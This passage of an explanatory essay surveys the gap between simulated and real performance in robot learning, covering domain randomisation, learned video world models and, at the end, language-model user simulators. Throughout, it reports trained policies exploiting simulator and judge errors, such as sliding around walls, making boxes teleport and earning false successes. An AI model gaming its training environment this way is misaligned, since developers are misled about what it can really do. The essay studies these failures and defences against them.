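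Aljalbout and colleagues also distinguish between how much simulation differs from reality and how much a policy's performance differs between the two. A policy can transfer from a poor simulator if it tolerates the simulator's errors. Even after training in a good simulator, a policy can fail in reality if it depends on the errors that remain.

### Noise that matches the robot

In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) simulated the Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across, using equations fitted to measurements of its sensors and motors. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to develop small neural networks that steered the simulated robot around obstacles in one task and towards a lamp in another. They ran each task with no noise in the simulation, with the noise level measured on the real robot, and with twice that level. They then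 loaded the networks onto the real Khepera and scored how closely its behaviour matched the simulation, with 10 as a perfect match.

| Noise in the simulation | Match when avoiding obstacles | Match when seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Each figure averages only five networks, and the experimenters scored them by eye. Individual failures are more informative. In the noiseless simulation, one robot circled the arena forever by turning exactly 90 degrees at each corner. Its network didn't react to obstacles on one side, but this did no harm as long as the circuit repeated exactly. The real robot never turned by quite the same angle twice, so it left the circuit and hit things.

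The other failure came from too much noise in the simulation. When one of the light-seeking robots faced the lamp, the light on its two sensors was slightly too weak to register. Simulated noise kept pushing the readings over the threshold, so the simulated robot drove forward. The real sensors were less noisy, so the real robot jittered from side to side and occasionally backed into the wall behind it.

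In the Doom experiment, the best agent was trained in a model with more randomness than the network had learned. The Khepera result shows that adding randomness is risky, because a search can come to depend on the noise too.

Jakobi later proposed using noise to hide whatever a simulator models badly. If engineers can't predict how much a foot will slip, they vary the slip at random, so the search gains nothing by relying on a particular amount. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, credit the idea with some success on a six-legged robot. They object that Jakobi gave no general method for choosing what to vary or by how much, so engineers must use trial and error.

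### The quadruped experiment

Mouret and colleagues studied a four-legged robot with eight motors, each of which swings back and forth once a second. Two numbers between 0 and 1 determine the whole gait:

motor angle = ±75° × p₁ − 75° × p₂ × sin(2πt − φ)

Here p₁ sets the posture around which the legs swing, p₂ sets how far they swing, and t is the time in seconds. The sign depends on the leg, and φ makes the lower motor of each leg run a quarter of a cycle behind the upper one. A gait's score is the distance the robot covers in ten seconds.

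Mouret and colleagues ran an evolutionary algorithm ten times in a physics simulator and tried the best gait from each run on a real robot. These gaits covered 1,294 mm on average in simulation and 411 mm in reality. The standard deviation of the real distances was 425 mm, so some gaits transferred far better than others. They attribute most of the gap to ground contact, because the simulator could not reproduce fine slipping. Gaits that keep the robot off balance are also harder to simulate, since an unstable body magnifies small errors.

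Because only two numbers defined the robot's gait, researchers could map every possible gait. They ran 5,500 trials in simulation and another 5,500 on the real robot, which took more than 15 hours of walking. The simulated map had four main peaks, but the real one seemed to have only one important peak. Gaits in one corner of the map scored very well in simulation but very badly on the robot.

Part of one peak on the simulated map overlapped with the peak on the real map. Many gaits there covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and in reality, about as far as gaits that people had tuned by hand. The simulator was therefore good enough to find a working gait. Many runs of the search missed it because they compared only simulated distances, which were no greater on this peak than on the peaks that did not exist in reality.

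### Learning where to trust the simulator

Mouret and colleagues' transferability approach adds a second score, an estimate of how closely a gait's real movement will match its simulated movement. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm evolves 40 gaits at a time in simulation for 200 generations.
2. Every 20 generations, the experimenters run one gait on the robot, the one that differs most from the others, and record how far its real path departs from the simulated one.
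3. The algorithm predicts this mismatch for untested gaits from the tested gaits that most resemble them. It compares gaits by three features of their simulated behaviour: the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading.
4. It favours gaits that combine a long simulated distance with a small predicted mismatch.
5. At the end, it returns the gait with the longest simulated distance among those whose predicted match is above a chosen threshold.

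The prediction in step 3 is a weighted average of the mismatches measured so far. Suppose the robot's real path was 10 cm off with a smooth gait and 90 cm off with a bouncing gait. A new gait differs from the smooth one by 1 unit and from the bouncing one by 3. If each weight is the inverse square of the difference, the weights are 1 and 1/9, and the predicted mismatch is 18 cm.

Learning to recognise untrustworthy gaits can be much simpler than learning the real distance directly, because predicting distance from a few trials amounts to building a new simulator of a complicated body. In many simulators, for example, robots sometimes leap unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a limit on body height is enough to exclude those cases.

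*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (Cully and Mouret, 2013) reports that, with about ten real trials, the method found gaits that covered similar distances in simulation (1.19 m) and in reality (1.09 m). This result was significantly better than those Mouret and colleagues got by optimising directly on the robot with 20 trials, or by adjusting the best simulated gait on the robot in ten steps. Cully and Mouret report that the approach has also produced walking gaits for six-legged and two-legged robots with no more than 25 real trials.

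The method gave up about a quarter of the achievable distance, since the best possible gait covers about 1,500 mm in reality. Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, object that such methods can find only movements that the simulator models accurately, which may draw the search towards simple, slow ones.

MOPO and MOReL involve a similar trade-off. Their uncertainty estimates cannot reveal an error that every available simulator shares, such as a wrong law of friction, but trials on a real robot can.

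Nygaard and colleagues avoided the simulator and evolved gaits and leg lengths on a real four-legged robot. Each experiment took 192 trials of at most a minute each. They also showed that the same robot can behave differently later. When they lowered the supply voltage, the motors' speed and torque fell by about 20%, and a gait evolved at full voltage lost 38% of its speed. Evolving again at the lower voltage restored comparable performance at low and moderate speeds. A draining battery has the same effect as lowering the voltage, and engineers rarely model batteries, according to Aljalbout and colleagues.

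### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation extends Jakobi's idea from noisy sensors to the physics. Engineers train one policy on many versions of the simulator, each with its own randomly drawn masses, friction and delays. These values stay fixed throughout a rollout, so the policy has to cope with a consistently heavy cart or slippery floor. A trick that works at only one value of friction fails in most versions, which lowers the policy's average score.

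Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies trained in simulation on two laboratory machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They trained some policies on a single simulator that used the manufacturer's values, and others on randomised simulators. The single-simulator policies all solved the tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial. The policies from randomised simulators worked in most trials without training on any real data.

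These tasks are well suited to simulation because engineers can write down the equations of motion for, say, a ball on a plate, and the uncertainty is mostly about a few constants. Randomising those constants is then likely to produce some simulated versions close to the real machine, but it can't add an effect that the equations omit.

### Why the best simulated score is too high

Randomisation reduces exploitation without removing it, because a policy can still fit the particular simulators in its training set. Muratore and colleagues call the resulting overestimate the simulation optimization bias. Let J(θ) be the average return of policy θ over all the simulators that could be drawn, and Ĵₙ(θ) its average over the n simulators actually drawn. Then:

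average of [ highest Ĵₙ(θ) over all θ ] ≥ highest J(θ) over all θ

The average on the left is over all possible draws of n simulators. The bias is the left side minus the right.

This is another case of the optimizer's curse, because each policy's score is correct on average over the draws, but training picks the highest.

The warehouse cart shows how the bias depends on n. Suppose its designers think the polished floor is equally likely to grip or to be slippery. As before, the slow approach earns 5.0 on either floor, while the fast approach earns 7.5 if the floor grips and −52.5 if the cart slides. The slow approach is much better on average. But if every simulator in the draw has a floor that grips, training selects the fast approach and gives it a score of 7.5.

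| Simulators in training | Average winning score | Average true return of the chosen approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 | −8.75 |
| 2 | 5.63 | −1.88 |
| 3 | 5.31 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 5.08 | 4.14 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 4.97 |

The best policy's true value is 5.0, so the bias with one simulator is only 1.25. The policy that training selects falls short of its training score by 15. This shortfall is larger than the bias because the bias compares the winning score with the value of the best policy, and the selected policy may be far worse.

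Muratore and colleagues prove that the best policy's average score on the simulators used to select it never rises, on average, as simulators are added. Leaving out each simulator in turn from a set of n + 1 gives n + 1 overlapping sets of n. A policy's average score on the full set equals the mean of its average scores on these smaller sets. Selecting the best policy separately for each smaller set gives a mean at least as high as using one policy for all of them, so the best score on the larger set is, on average, no higher than the best score on a smaller one.

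One algorithm decides when to stop training by checking whether a policy has overfitted its simulators. It trains a candidate policy on one set of simulators, then trains several reference policies on other sets. If the reference policies do much better than the candidate on the reference policies' simulators, the candidate has probably overfitted, and the algorithm starts again with more simulators. Most of the computation can go into training policies that never run on the robot.

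The guarantee covers only new simulators from the same distribution. If the real floor is more slippery than any in the designers' range, the candidate can pass every comparison and still slide into a shelf. An ensemble has the same weakness when all its networks learned from the same wrong labels.

### Simulators that rank policies wrongly

A simulator that overrates every policy by the same amount would still be useful for choosing between them. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested whether Habitat, a popular simulator, could be used to choose between policies for robots that navigate indoors. They scanned a laboratory in 3D, copied it into Habitat and ran nine policies in both places. With the settings of a public competition that year, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. On a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation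 was 0.60, and 9 of the 36 pairs of policies changed order between simulation and reality.

Most of the problem came from how Habitat simulated collisions with walls. A simulated robot that hit a wall at an angle slid along it, while a real robot stops on contact. Policies trained at large scale had learned to take shortcuts by sliding around obstacles, and some of their paths were shorter than the shortest path a real robot could take. After Kadian and colleagues changed a few settings, the correlation for success rose to 0.84, and the number of reversed pairs fell to 5. Because they chose the settings that gave the best correlation, the correlation might be lower for new policies.

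The flaw was still distorting research six years later. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) examined a simple network design that had nearly matched a much larger one at finding the place shown in a photograph. The published code allowed sliding, Habitat's default. In the paper's simulated tests, the simple design succeeded 83.6% of the time with sliding and 31.7% without it. The larger network, which had first been trained to judge the relative position of two cameras, fell only from 90.5% to 81.7%.

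Part of the drop reflects a harder task, since a robot that stops at walls often gets stuck. But the two designs were 50 points apart without sliding and only 7 points apart with it, so comparing them under the default setting, with sliding on, would have told a researcher very little about which one to put on a robot. By 2025 most researchers knew to turn sliding off, but widely used code still contained the error.

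### Hands, legs and drones

The best-known successes came from training at very large scale. Aljalbout and colleagues attribute breakthroughs in walking, flying and handling objects to simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. Four-legged robots trained this way cross rough ground reliably. Muratore and colleagues cite OpenAI's robot hand, which turned a cube in its fingers, as a success of domain randomisation. In drone racing, policies that relied on simulated training beat human champions, most famously in 2023.

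These feats show that long optimisation in an imperfect simulator can produce behaviour that works at the limits of a real machine. The drone is the strongest counterexample to the view that search must end in exploiting simulator errors, because racing leaves little room for the slow, cautious behaviour that Nygaard and colleagues associate with transferable gaits. But these successes don't show how often transfer fails, because developers usually publicise the policies that worked. Success rates measured both in simulation and on real robots, across many ordinary tasks, are better evidence.

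Robots can learn some simple skills without a simulator. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that real robots can learn to open a door or stack Lego blocks in two to four hours of practice. They also planned with learned video models and found that the planner could exploit the models' inaccuracies.

### Simulated and real success rates in 2026

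The clearest recent comparison comes from *RESET* (2026), in which a language model revises a robot's program over two to eight rounds of simulated trials. The method starts from a demonstration on one two-armed robot, the xTrainer, and then adapts the skill to other robots in simulation. The finished programs ran on four physical robots without further changes:

| Robot | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
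|---|---|---|
| xTrainer | 97% | 91% (73 of 80) |
| Dual-arm Franka | 96% | 95% (76 of 80) |
| ARX LIFT2 | 80% | 76% (61 of 80) |
| Unitree G1 (humanoid) | 84% | 33% (13 of 40) |

The gap between simulated and real performance is 1 to 6 percentage points on the three robots with fixed bases and about 51 points on the humanoid, the G1. The G1 ran four of the eight tasks, so its figures aren't fully comparable with the others. Even so, its simulated score didn't indicate how poorly it would do in reality. That score was higher than the ARX's, although the ARX did more than twice as well in reality.

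*RESET* also compares individual real and simulated trials. After each real trial on two of the robots, the researchers recreated the arrangement of objects in the simulator and ran the same program. The outcomes matched in 95% of trials on the xTrainer and 90% on the ARX. When nearly every trial succeeds, most outcomes match by chance. If the simulated and real outcomes were unrelated, they would agree about 89% of the time on the xTrainer but only about 66% on the ARX. The ARX result is therefore stronger evidence that the simulator can predict which trials will fail. The ARX also played no part in building the simulated world.

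Other tests showed larger gaps, even for robot arms. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Among paired trials with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only in reality. GR00T N1.7, a general-purpose robot policy, put a single object in a bin in 9 of 9 simulated trials but only 3 of 9 real ones. The main reason was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and moved when the robot touched it. This simulator error would hurt even a policy that had never searched for weaknesses in the simulator.

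A few real trials can greatly improve skills learned in simulation, depending on how a method uses them. *SimEX* (2026) tested a robot arm on moving a plate, folding a towel and scanning a barcode. Programs that went straight from simulation to the robot succeeded in 2 of 30 trials. The paper's own method, which develops skills in simulation and then repairs them after five real trials per task, succeeded in 26 of 30. The five trials took about ten minutes. Two other adaptive methods given the same number of real trials succeeded in only 2 and 3 of 30.

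Humanoid robots remain well behind. In *HumanoidToolBench* (2026), GR00T N1.7 trained on simulated demonstrations and then on real ones, and succeeded in 18 of 40 real trials of choosing and using a tool to move or retrieve a ball. ACT, an older and simpler policy, succeeded in 4 of 40 after the same two stages of training. *Zero-HLM* (2026) uses simulation to produce demonstrations. Only 25% to 34% of its simulated attempts succeeded, but failures in simulation matter little, and it collected 50 successful demonstrations 1.8 times as fast as people steering a real robot.

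Even with gaps of this size, simulators can be useful for comparing policies. *SO-101 Bench* concludes that its simulated success rates are an upper bound on real ones, but that comparisons between policies still hold in reality. *H2RBench* (2026) reports that simulated scores strongly predicted real ones for four methods of teaching robots from human demonstrations. In *LocoManiLab* (2026), three policies for the G1 ranked in the same overall order in simulation and in reality, although two of them swapped places on one task. Three policies would match in order by chance one time in six. The researchers also trained the real versions separately on real demonstrations, so the result is weak evidence about transfer.

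Test conditions can also create a gap between simulated and real results. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), which tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on robot tasks, ends a simulated trial when the model runs out of time or calls, but has no preset limit on either in its real trials. A difference in success rates between the two would partly reflect those rules.

### How far the gap has closed

On one reading, the gap between simulated and real performance has largely closed for some tasks. *RESET*'s results on the three fixed robots support this reading, as do the results from Muratore and colleagues' balancing machines and the racing drones. In these cases, a policy or program did nearly as well outside the simulator as inside it, or at least well enough to do the job. None of the simulators was perfect, so exploiting their errors was always possible in principle, but the finished behaviour mostly did not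 depend on those errors.

Most of the evidence better fits the more cautious reading, that the gap closed only where engineers know the physics well, trials are easy to run and feedback is fast. The balancing tasks have equations of motion that fit on a page. The quadruped's search needed about ten real trials to find which part of the simulator to trust, and *SimEX* needed fifteen in all. Kadian and colleagues linked the poor predictions to sliding by running the same policies on a real robot. Without that robot, the competition's rankings would have looked sound.

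The best objection to the cautious reading is that policies can transfer without any real training data, as they did in Muratore and colleagues' experiments. But this weakens only part of that reading, because the engineers still relied on known physics and the manufacturer's measurements, and they learned which policies worked by trying them on the machines. The policies trained on one simulator had also solved the tasks in simulation, so a high simulated score alone could not have distinguished them from the policies that transferred.

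Favourable conditions don't guarantee success. The G1 is subject to the same physics as a fixed arm, and researchers can repeat a trial on it in minutes, yet *RESET*'s programs failed on it two times in three. *SimEX*'s plate task involves no cloth or other soft material, yet the programs that came straight from simulation failed all ten trials. Quick trials do let researchers discover such failures sooner and try to correct them.

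Robotics offers less guidance on simulators of people. Aljalbout and colleagues include human behaviour among the sources of the reality gap, because real people react to context and often act irrationally. Robot simulators usually replace them with simple figures that follow preset paths or react to the robot in basic ways. A policy could exploit wrong assumptions about how these figures behave, for example by driving straight at a simulated pedestrian who always steps aside. An engineer can weigh a plastic bin and correct its mass in the simulator, but no comparable measurement would establish how every pedestrian will react.

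## Whether larger learned world models solve the problem

Engineers can correct a hand-written simulator one measurement at a time, but they usually improve a learned model by making it larger and training it on more data. These models now include video generators with billions of parameters. Some people expect the errors to shrink with scale until none is worth exploiting, while sceptics expect a stronger search to find whatever errors remain.

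The optimizer's curse gives a rough estimate of how much a model must improve to offset more search. If errors are independent and equally large for every plan, going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the expected overestimate from 3.2 to 4.9 standard deviations of error. A modest improvement in the model, making its errors a third smaller, could offset that increase. But a policy in training doesn't draw plans at random. Like the cross-entropy method, it can move step by step into a flaw in the model that random draws would miss. A larger model then helps only if it removes the flaw or makes it harder to reach.

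### Practising inside a generated video

Many current robots run a vision-language-action policy, which reads a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements. Such a policy usually learns by imitating demonstrations. Researchers can then let it practise inside a video model:

1. They give the video model a few recorded frames of a scene.
2. The policy reads the latest frame and outputs a short run of actions, often eight.
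3. The video model generates the frames that should follow from those actions.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with the policy now reading generated frames, until the attempt ends.
5. A second model judges from the video whether the attempt succeeded, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
6. A learning algorithm compares several attempts from the same start and makes the actions in the better ones more likely.

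For the last step, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, run groups of eight attempts and weight each one by its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If two of the eight succeed, each success gets 1.62 and each failure gets −0.54. If only one succeeds, that success gets 2.47. A false success therefore has the most influence on a hard task, where the policy's other attempts all fail.

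The judge can make mistakes too. In *WMPO* (2025), an early method of this type, the judge slides a window along the video and counts the attempt as a success if any clip scores above a threshold. If it wrongly passed 1% of clips and its mistakes were independent, it would pass 26% of failed attempts with 30 clips.

### Imagined success

The typical error is a video in which the gripper grasps and lifts an object that the same actions would miss in reality. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, found this to be especially common when the gripper is only slightly out of place. *VLAW* (2026) attributes such overly optimistic predictions to training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations, which give the model few examples of failures such as a falling cup.

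In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took action sequences that worked, altered them, for example by opening the gripper too early, and ran them in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot-arm tasks. They then used Cosmos Policy, a released model, to score the sequences. On one group of tasks, it gave 79% of the 484 failures a score in the upper half of the scale. It scored successes only 0.002 higher on average, so the scores contained practically no information about which actions would work.

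Fine-tuning on executed failures and successes lowered that 79% to 30%. The fine-tuned model ranked a success above a failure 74% of the time, up from 50%, but it also wrongly classified more real successes as failures, 38% instead of about 31%. On another group of tasks, it was still no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues had not searched for the model's weak points, so these errors are common even without optimisation.

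A policy in training does search for errors in the world model. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a simulated humanoid had to pick up a box. The policy learned to move a hand into a lifting pose, which made the box teleport into its grasp. In another rollout, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it. The researchers ran these policies on the real robot and retrained the model on the recordings, and the exploits stopped working.

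### Evidence for optimism

The most ambitious result comes from the video game Minecraft. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) built Dreamer 4, which has 2 billion parameters, to find diamonds. Finding one takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never practised in the game. It found a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes and made an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds, in 29%. An agent that started from Google's Gemma 3 model and learned by imitation made the pickaxe in 11%.

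The world model learned mostly from video alone. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the players' actions for only 100 hours of the video, its accuracy improved at least 85% as much as when they supplied all the actions. People playing inside the model completed 14 of 16 set tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model, where large structures appeared after the player had placed a few blocks.

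This is good evidence that practice in a learned model can improve behaviour over long tasks, but weaker evidence that the model has few exploitable errors, because training penalised the policy for departing from its imitation of human play. To avoid optimistic predictions, Hafner and colleagues also trained the model's predictions on a representative sample of play, without the extra successful excerpts used to train the policy. They describe the model as "far from a full clone of the game", with a memory of under ten seconds and unreliable predictions of what the player is carrying.

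Sharma and colleagues tested policies on real robot arms, with 50 trials of each of four tasks. Policies trained only by imitation succeeded in 28.5% of trials on average. Further training raised this to 45% in a conventional simulator and 67.5% in a video model. The video-trained policy did better even though the conventional simulator included copies of the test scenes, which the video-trained policy had not practised on. But the two kinds of training also used different rewards, so the comparison isn't purely between simulators. The video model had only 600 million parameters, so a useful model doesn't have to be among the largest.

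Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, report the strongest gains over earlier methods. Their WoVR system uses a 5-billion-parameter video model. They started from policies trained on either one demonstration per task or the full set, then compared WoVR with WMPO. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Test | Before practice | After WMPO | After WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, one demonstration per task | 40.5 | 50.9 | 69.5 |
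| LIBERO, all demonstrations | 88.1 | 92.4 | 96.0 |
| Real Franka arm, three tasks | 51.1 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| Real Piper arm, three other tasks | 15.5 | 18.9 | 28.9 |

The first two rows show transfer from a learned simulator to LIBERO, a hand-written physics simulator. The last two rows show transfer to real robot arms, with 30 trials per task. WoVR improved the policy on both arms, but on the Piper, which has less precise control, the policy still failed in more than two-thirds of trials.

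### Limiting trust in the model

One of WoVR's two main safeguards shortens the stretch that the model has to predict. Some rollouts start from recorded frames just before the point where the original policy tends to fail, so the model doesn't have to generate the long lead-up, where its errors would build up. MBPO's short rollouts from real states work similarly.

The second safeguard is to retrain the model on recordings of the improved policy. Jiang and colleagues first train the model on 1,500 recordings of the original policy and let the policy improve inside it. They then record the improved policy 1,000 times and retrain the model on those recordings too. Before the retraining, the success rate inside the model could keep rising while the rate in LIBERO lagged behind. Afterwards, the two rates moved closer together.

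On two of the four groups of LIBERO tasks, the full system raised success from 50.0% to 82.5%. Success reached 79.7% without the special starting points and 77.5% without the refresh, even with 1,000 extra recordings of the original policy to compensate for the missing refresh. Removing either safeguard alone left most of the gain, which suggests that exploitation did limited harm over this amount of training. Jiang and colleagues did not report results with both removed.

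Other experiments also favour updating the world model. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a world model compares candidate actions. Late in training, when a fixed model most clearly favoured one action, that choice proved correct 53% to 64% of the time, compared with 88% to 93% for a model that kept learning. These figures come from a single training run. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a first round of practice raised a real robot's success rate by 23.4 and 13.3 percentage points on two tasks. Retraining the model on the new policy's behaviour and practising again added an average of 13.3 points.

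*HaWMPO*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), adds a separate detector of unreliable video. They trained the detector by generating clips from recorded actions and measuring how far each clip departed from what the camera had recorded. During practice, it gives each new clip a score H between 0 (reliable) and 1 (unreliable), and the system reduces the reward accordingly:

adjusted reward = (1 − α × H) × reward

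With α at 0.3, a success in a video with a score of 0.8 earns a reward of 0.76. If the only other success in its group of eight is more reliable, with a score of 0.1, that success earns 0.97. Their advantages are then 1.34 and 1.86, instead of the 1.62 each would have without the discount. The discount affects advantages only when successes in the same group have different scores. When an imagined success is the only one in its group, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the discount, and the advantage is 2.47 with or without it.

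HaWMPO reached a 63.7% success rate on three groups of LIBERO tasks, compared with 48.7% before practice and 60.9% for a version of WoVR without the refresh. On a real humanoid robot, it succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, against 27 for the original policy and 29 for WoVR, though the three-trial difference from WoVR could easily be chance.

The detector did well on 50 clips that people had labelled, ranking a faulty clip above a sound one 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality did so only 31% of the time, worse than guessing, so the faulty clips in this sample tended to look better. A generator that produces sharper pictures is not necessarily safer for training a policy. Boney and colleagues' warning about added networks also applies to the detector, since a policy may learn to exploit its weaknesses.

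All these systems restrict how the policy uses the model or correct the model with new trials. Their success suggests that exploitation can be contained, but doesn't show that a larger model would make the restrictions unnecessary.

### What happens as models grow

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, varied model size most widely, training robot world models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters. Their prediction error followed a regular curve:

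error = A × C^(a − g × ln C) + E

C is the amount of computation used in training, and A, a, g and E are constants fitted to the results. E is the error that would remain with unlimited computation. A planner may be unable to exploit this error, since some of it may come from events that nobody could predict from the images. But these models always give the same prediction for the same input, so their errors repeat, and the rounding experiments showed that a search can find repeated errors.

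Larger models also led to better planning, both in simulation and on a real arm. When a robot picked something up, it kept the gripper closed until the task was complete only with models of at least 2 billion parameters. With smaller models, it often dropped the object. Zholus and colleagues ran more than 50,000 test episodes, but they kept the planner's settings fixed for each robot apart from the horizon. The results therefore show that a larger model helps a given planner, but not whether a stronger planner would find more errors in the larger model.

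Size can also hurt when data are scarce. In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) trained models with 6 million to 300 million parameters on 100,000 recorded steps from each of 26 Atari games. Larger models predicted new data better in 12 games and worse in 6. Size made little difference in another 6, and in the remaining 2, larger models did worse at first and then better. The harm came from overfitting, as the large models fitted their training data almost perfectly.

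Training one model on all 26 games removed this harm. Once the joint model was large enough to fit its data, making it larger never reduced its accuracy on any game. Kim also trained policies entirely inside the best single-game models. In the real games, the median policy closed 77% of the gap between random play and the expert that had supplied the data. On Amidar and Qbert, policies trained in a smaller, more accurate model did better than those trained in a larger one.

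There is little direct evidence on whether larger models are less likely to predict success when an action would fail. *MiraBench* (2026) gave video models situations that should end in failure. A 2-billion-parameter model showed success in 60% of its clips and a 14-billion-parameter model in none. But each model had only about 30 labelled clips, and the two come from different families, so their training may matter more than their size. *World-in-World* (2025) found that training on more recordings of actions and their results helped more than switching to a better video generator.

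Prediction error can also be a poor guide to a model's value for training. *DRILL* (2026) adjusts a world model according to how well policies perform after practising in it. Its model had 17% more error in predicting the next frame than a conventionally trained one, but its policies' success rate was 7.9 percentage points higher than that of one earlier method and 13.1 points higher than WMPO's. This is the objective mismatch that Lambert and colleagues described. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error in a policy's return in terms of errors in the predicted events and the predicted rewards, and works out how to divide a data budget between them. Enlarging the video model alone would not correct the judge's errors in predicting rewards.

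### Ranking policies inside a video model

Many researchers use video models to compare finished policies, which requires less trust in the models than training policies inside them. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that its model ranked policies in the right order even though it struggled to show objects being handled realistically. Later papers report high correlations with real results. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports 0.989, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each tested in 90 sessions. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88 for policies with a wide range of success rates.

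A high correlation can hide a large overestimate, since adding 20 points to every score would leave it unchanged. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 and also gives the fitted line:

predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5

A policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would score about 19% in the model, and one that succeeds 90% of the time about 84%. Before the model learned from recorded failures, the weaker policy would have scored 26%. *DreamTrue* (2026) found the same tendency in a baseline model, which turned failed grasps into successes. The paper's training method cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 points to 7.1. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made tasks easier than they really were.

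Rankings can also depend on a model's generation settings. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports that some models reversed the real ranking of two robot policies when generating frames in 2 refinement steps instead of 10 to save time.

The bigger limitation is that these policies generally did not train inside the model that ranked them, so they had no chance to adapt to its errors. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that exploits its flaws. Similarly, the maze robot's model in *CriticJEPA* could rank recorded plans to some extent, but not plans found by a long search.

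### A test that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would vary both model size and search strength. Zholus and colleagues varied model size but kept the search nearly fixed, and Jiang and colleagues studied longer training inside a model of one size. Neither design shows whether increasing model size reduces errors faster than stronger search finds them.

Researchers could train a family of world models that differ only in size on the same recordings, then freeze them. They would train policies inside each model for longer and longer, regularly testing them both in that model and in the true environment. The experiment would need many thousands of trials, so LIBERO or Minecraft could serve as the true environment. The same judge should score both sets of attempts, with people checking a sample, so that the judge's mistakes aren't attributed to the video model.

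The main measurements would be the gap between imagined and true success, and the amount of training at which true success peaks. Suppose true success peaks after 1,000 updates in a model with 1 billion parameters. If it peaked at a higher level and after 100,000 updates in a model ten times larger, increasing model size would be removing errors faster than search could find them. If it peaked after 1,200 updates while imagined success kept rising to 100%, the larger model would have barely delayed the exploitation of its errors.

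The experiment should also include a second set of models that researchers update with recordings of the policy as it improves. Comparing the two sets would separate the benefit of size from the benefit of new data. Results from the frozen models would be the better guide to uses where new trials are impossible or come too late.

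## What carries over from simulated people to real ones

Developers often train and test assistants on user simulators, because access to real people is limited and a half-trained assistant can do harm. In this training, the user is the environment, the assistant's reply is the action, and the transition function determines what the user writes next. Most user simulators are general-purpose language models prompted to play a customer or a student. They are unusual world models because nobody has fitted them to the behaviour of the people they stand in for.

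A simulator can behave unlike people even when nobody has optimised anything against it. The sign of exploitation is instead that further training lowers the score with people, or with a second simulator, while the score in the original simulator stays high.

### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the fit between simulated and real users on its own. They used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which someone asks an AI agent for help with something such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks, then had 31 language models play the same roles with the same agent.

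The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real ones. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to complain, while simulators tended to change the subject politely. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulator. The experiment involved no training, so this gap of up to 14 points reflects only how poorly the simulators matched people.

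Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity into a single score out of 100. People compared with other people scored 92.7, and the best simulator scored 76.0. A prompt that described real customers, based on these findings, made GPT-5-mini more lifelike in some respects, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a small test.

### The study with 283 people

A simulator that differs from people could still be good enough to train on. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of one small assistant, a 3-billion-parameter model, against different simulators. Everything else stayed the same:

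1. The simulator receives a summary of what a real user once wanted, such as a more concise version of a text. The assistant doesn't see the summary.
2. The simulator and the assistant converse for up to five turns each.
3. Two other language models, which do see the summary, grade the conversation from 0 to 10.
4. A learning algorithm makes the replies from better-graded conversations more likely.

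The simplest simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model told to act as a user. The fitted simulator was the same model trained further on the users' messages in about 270,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with OpenAI's chatbots.

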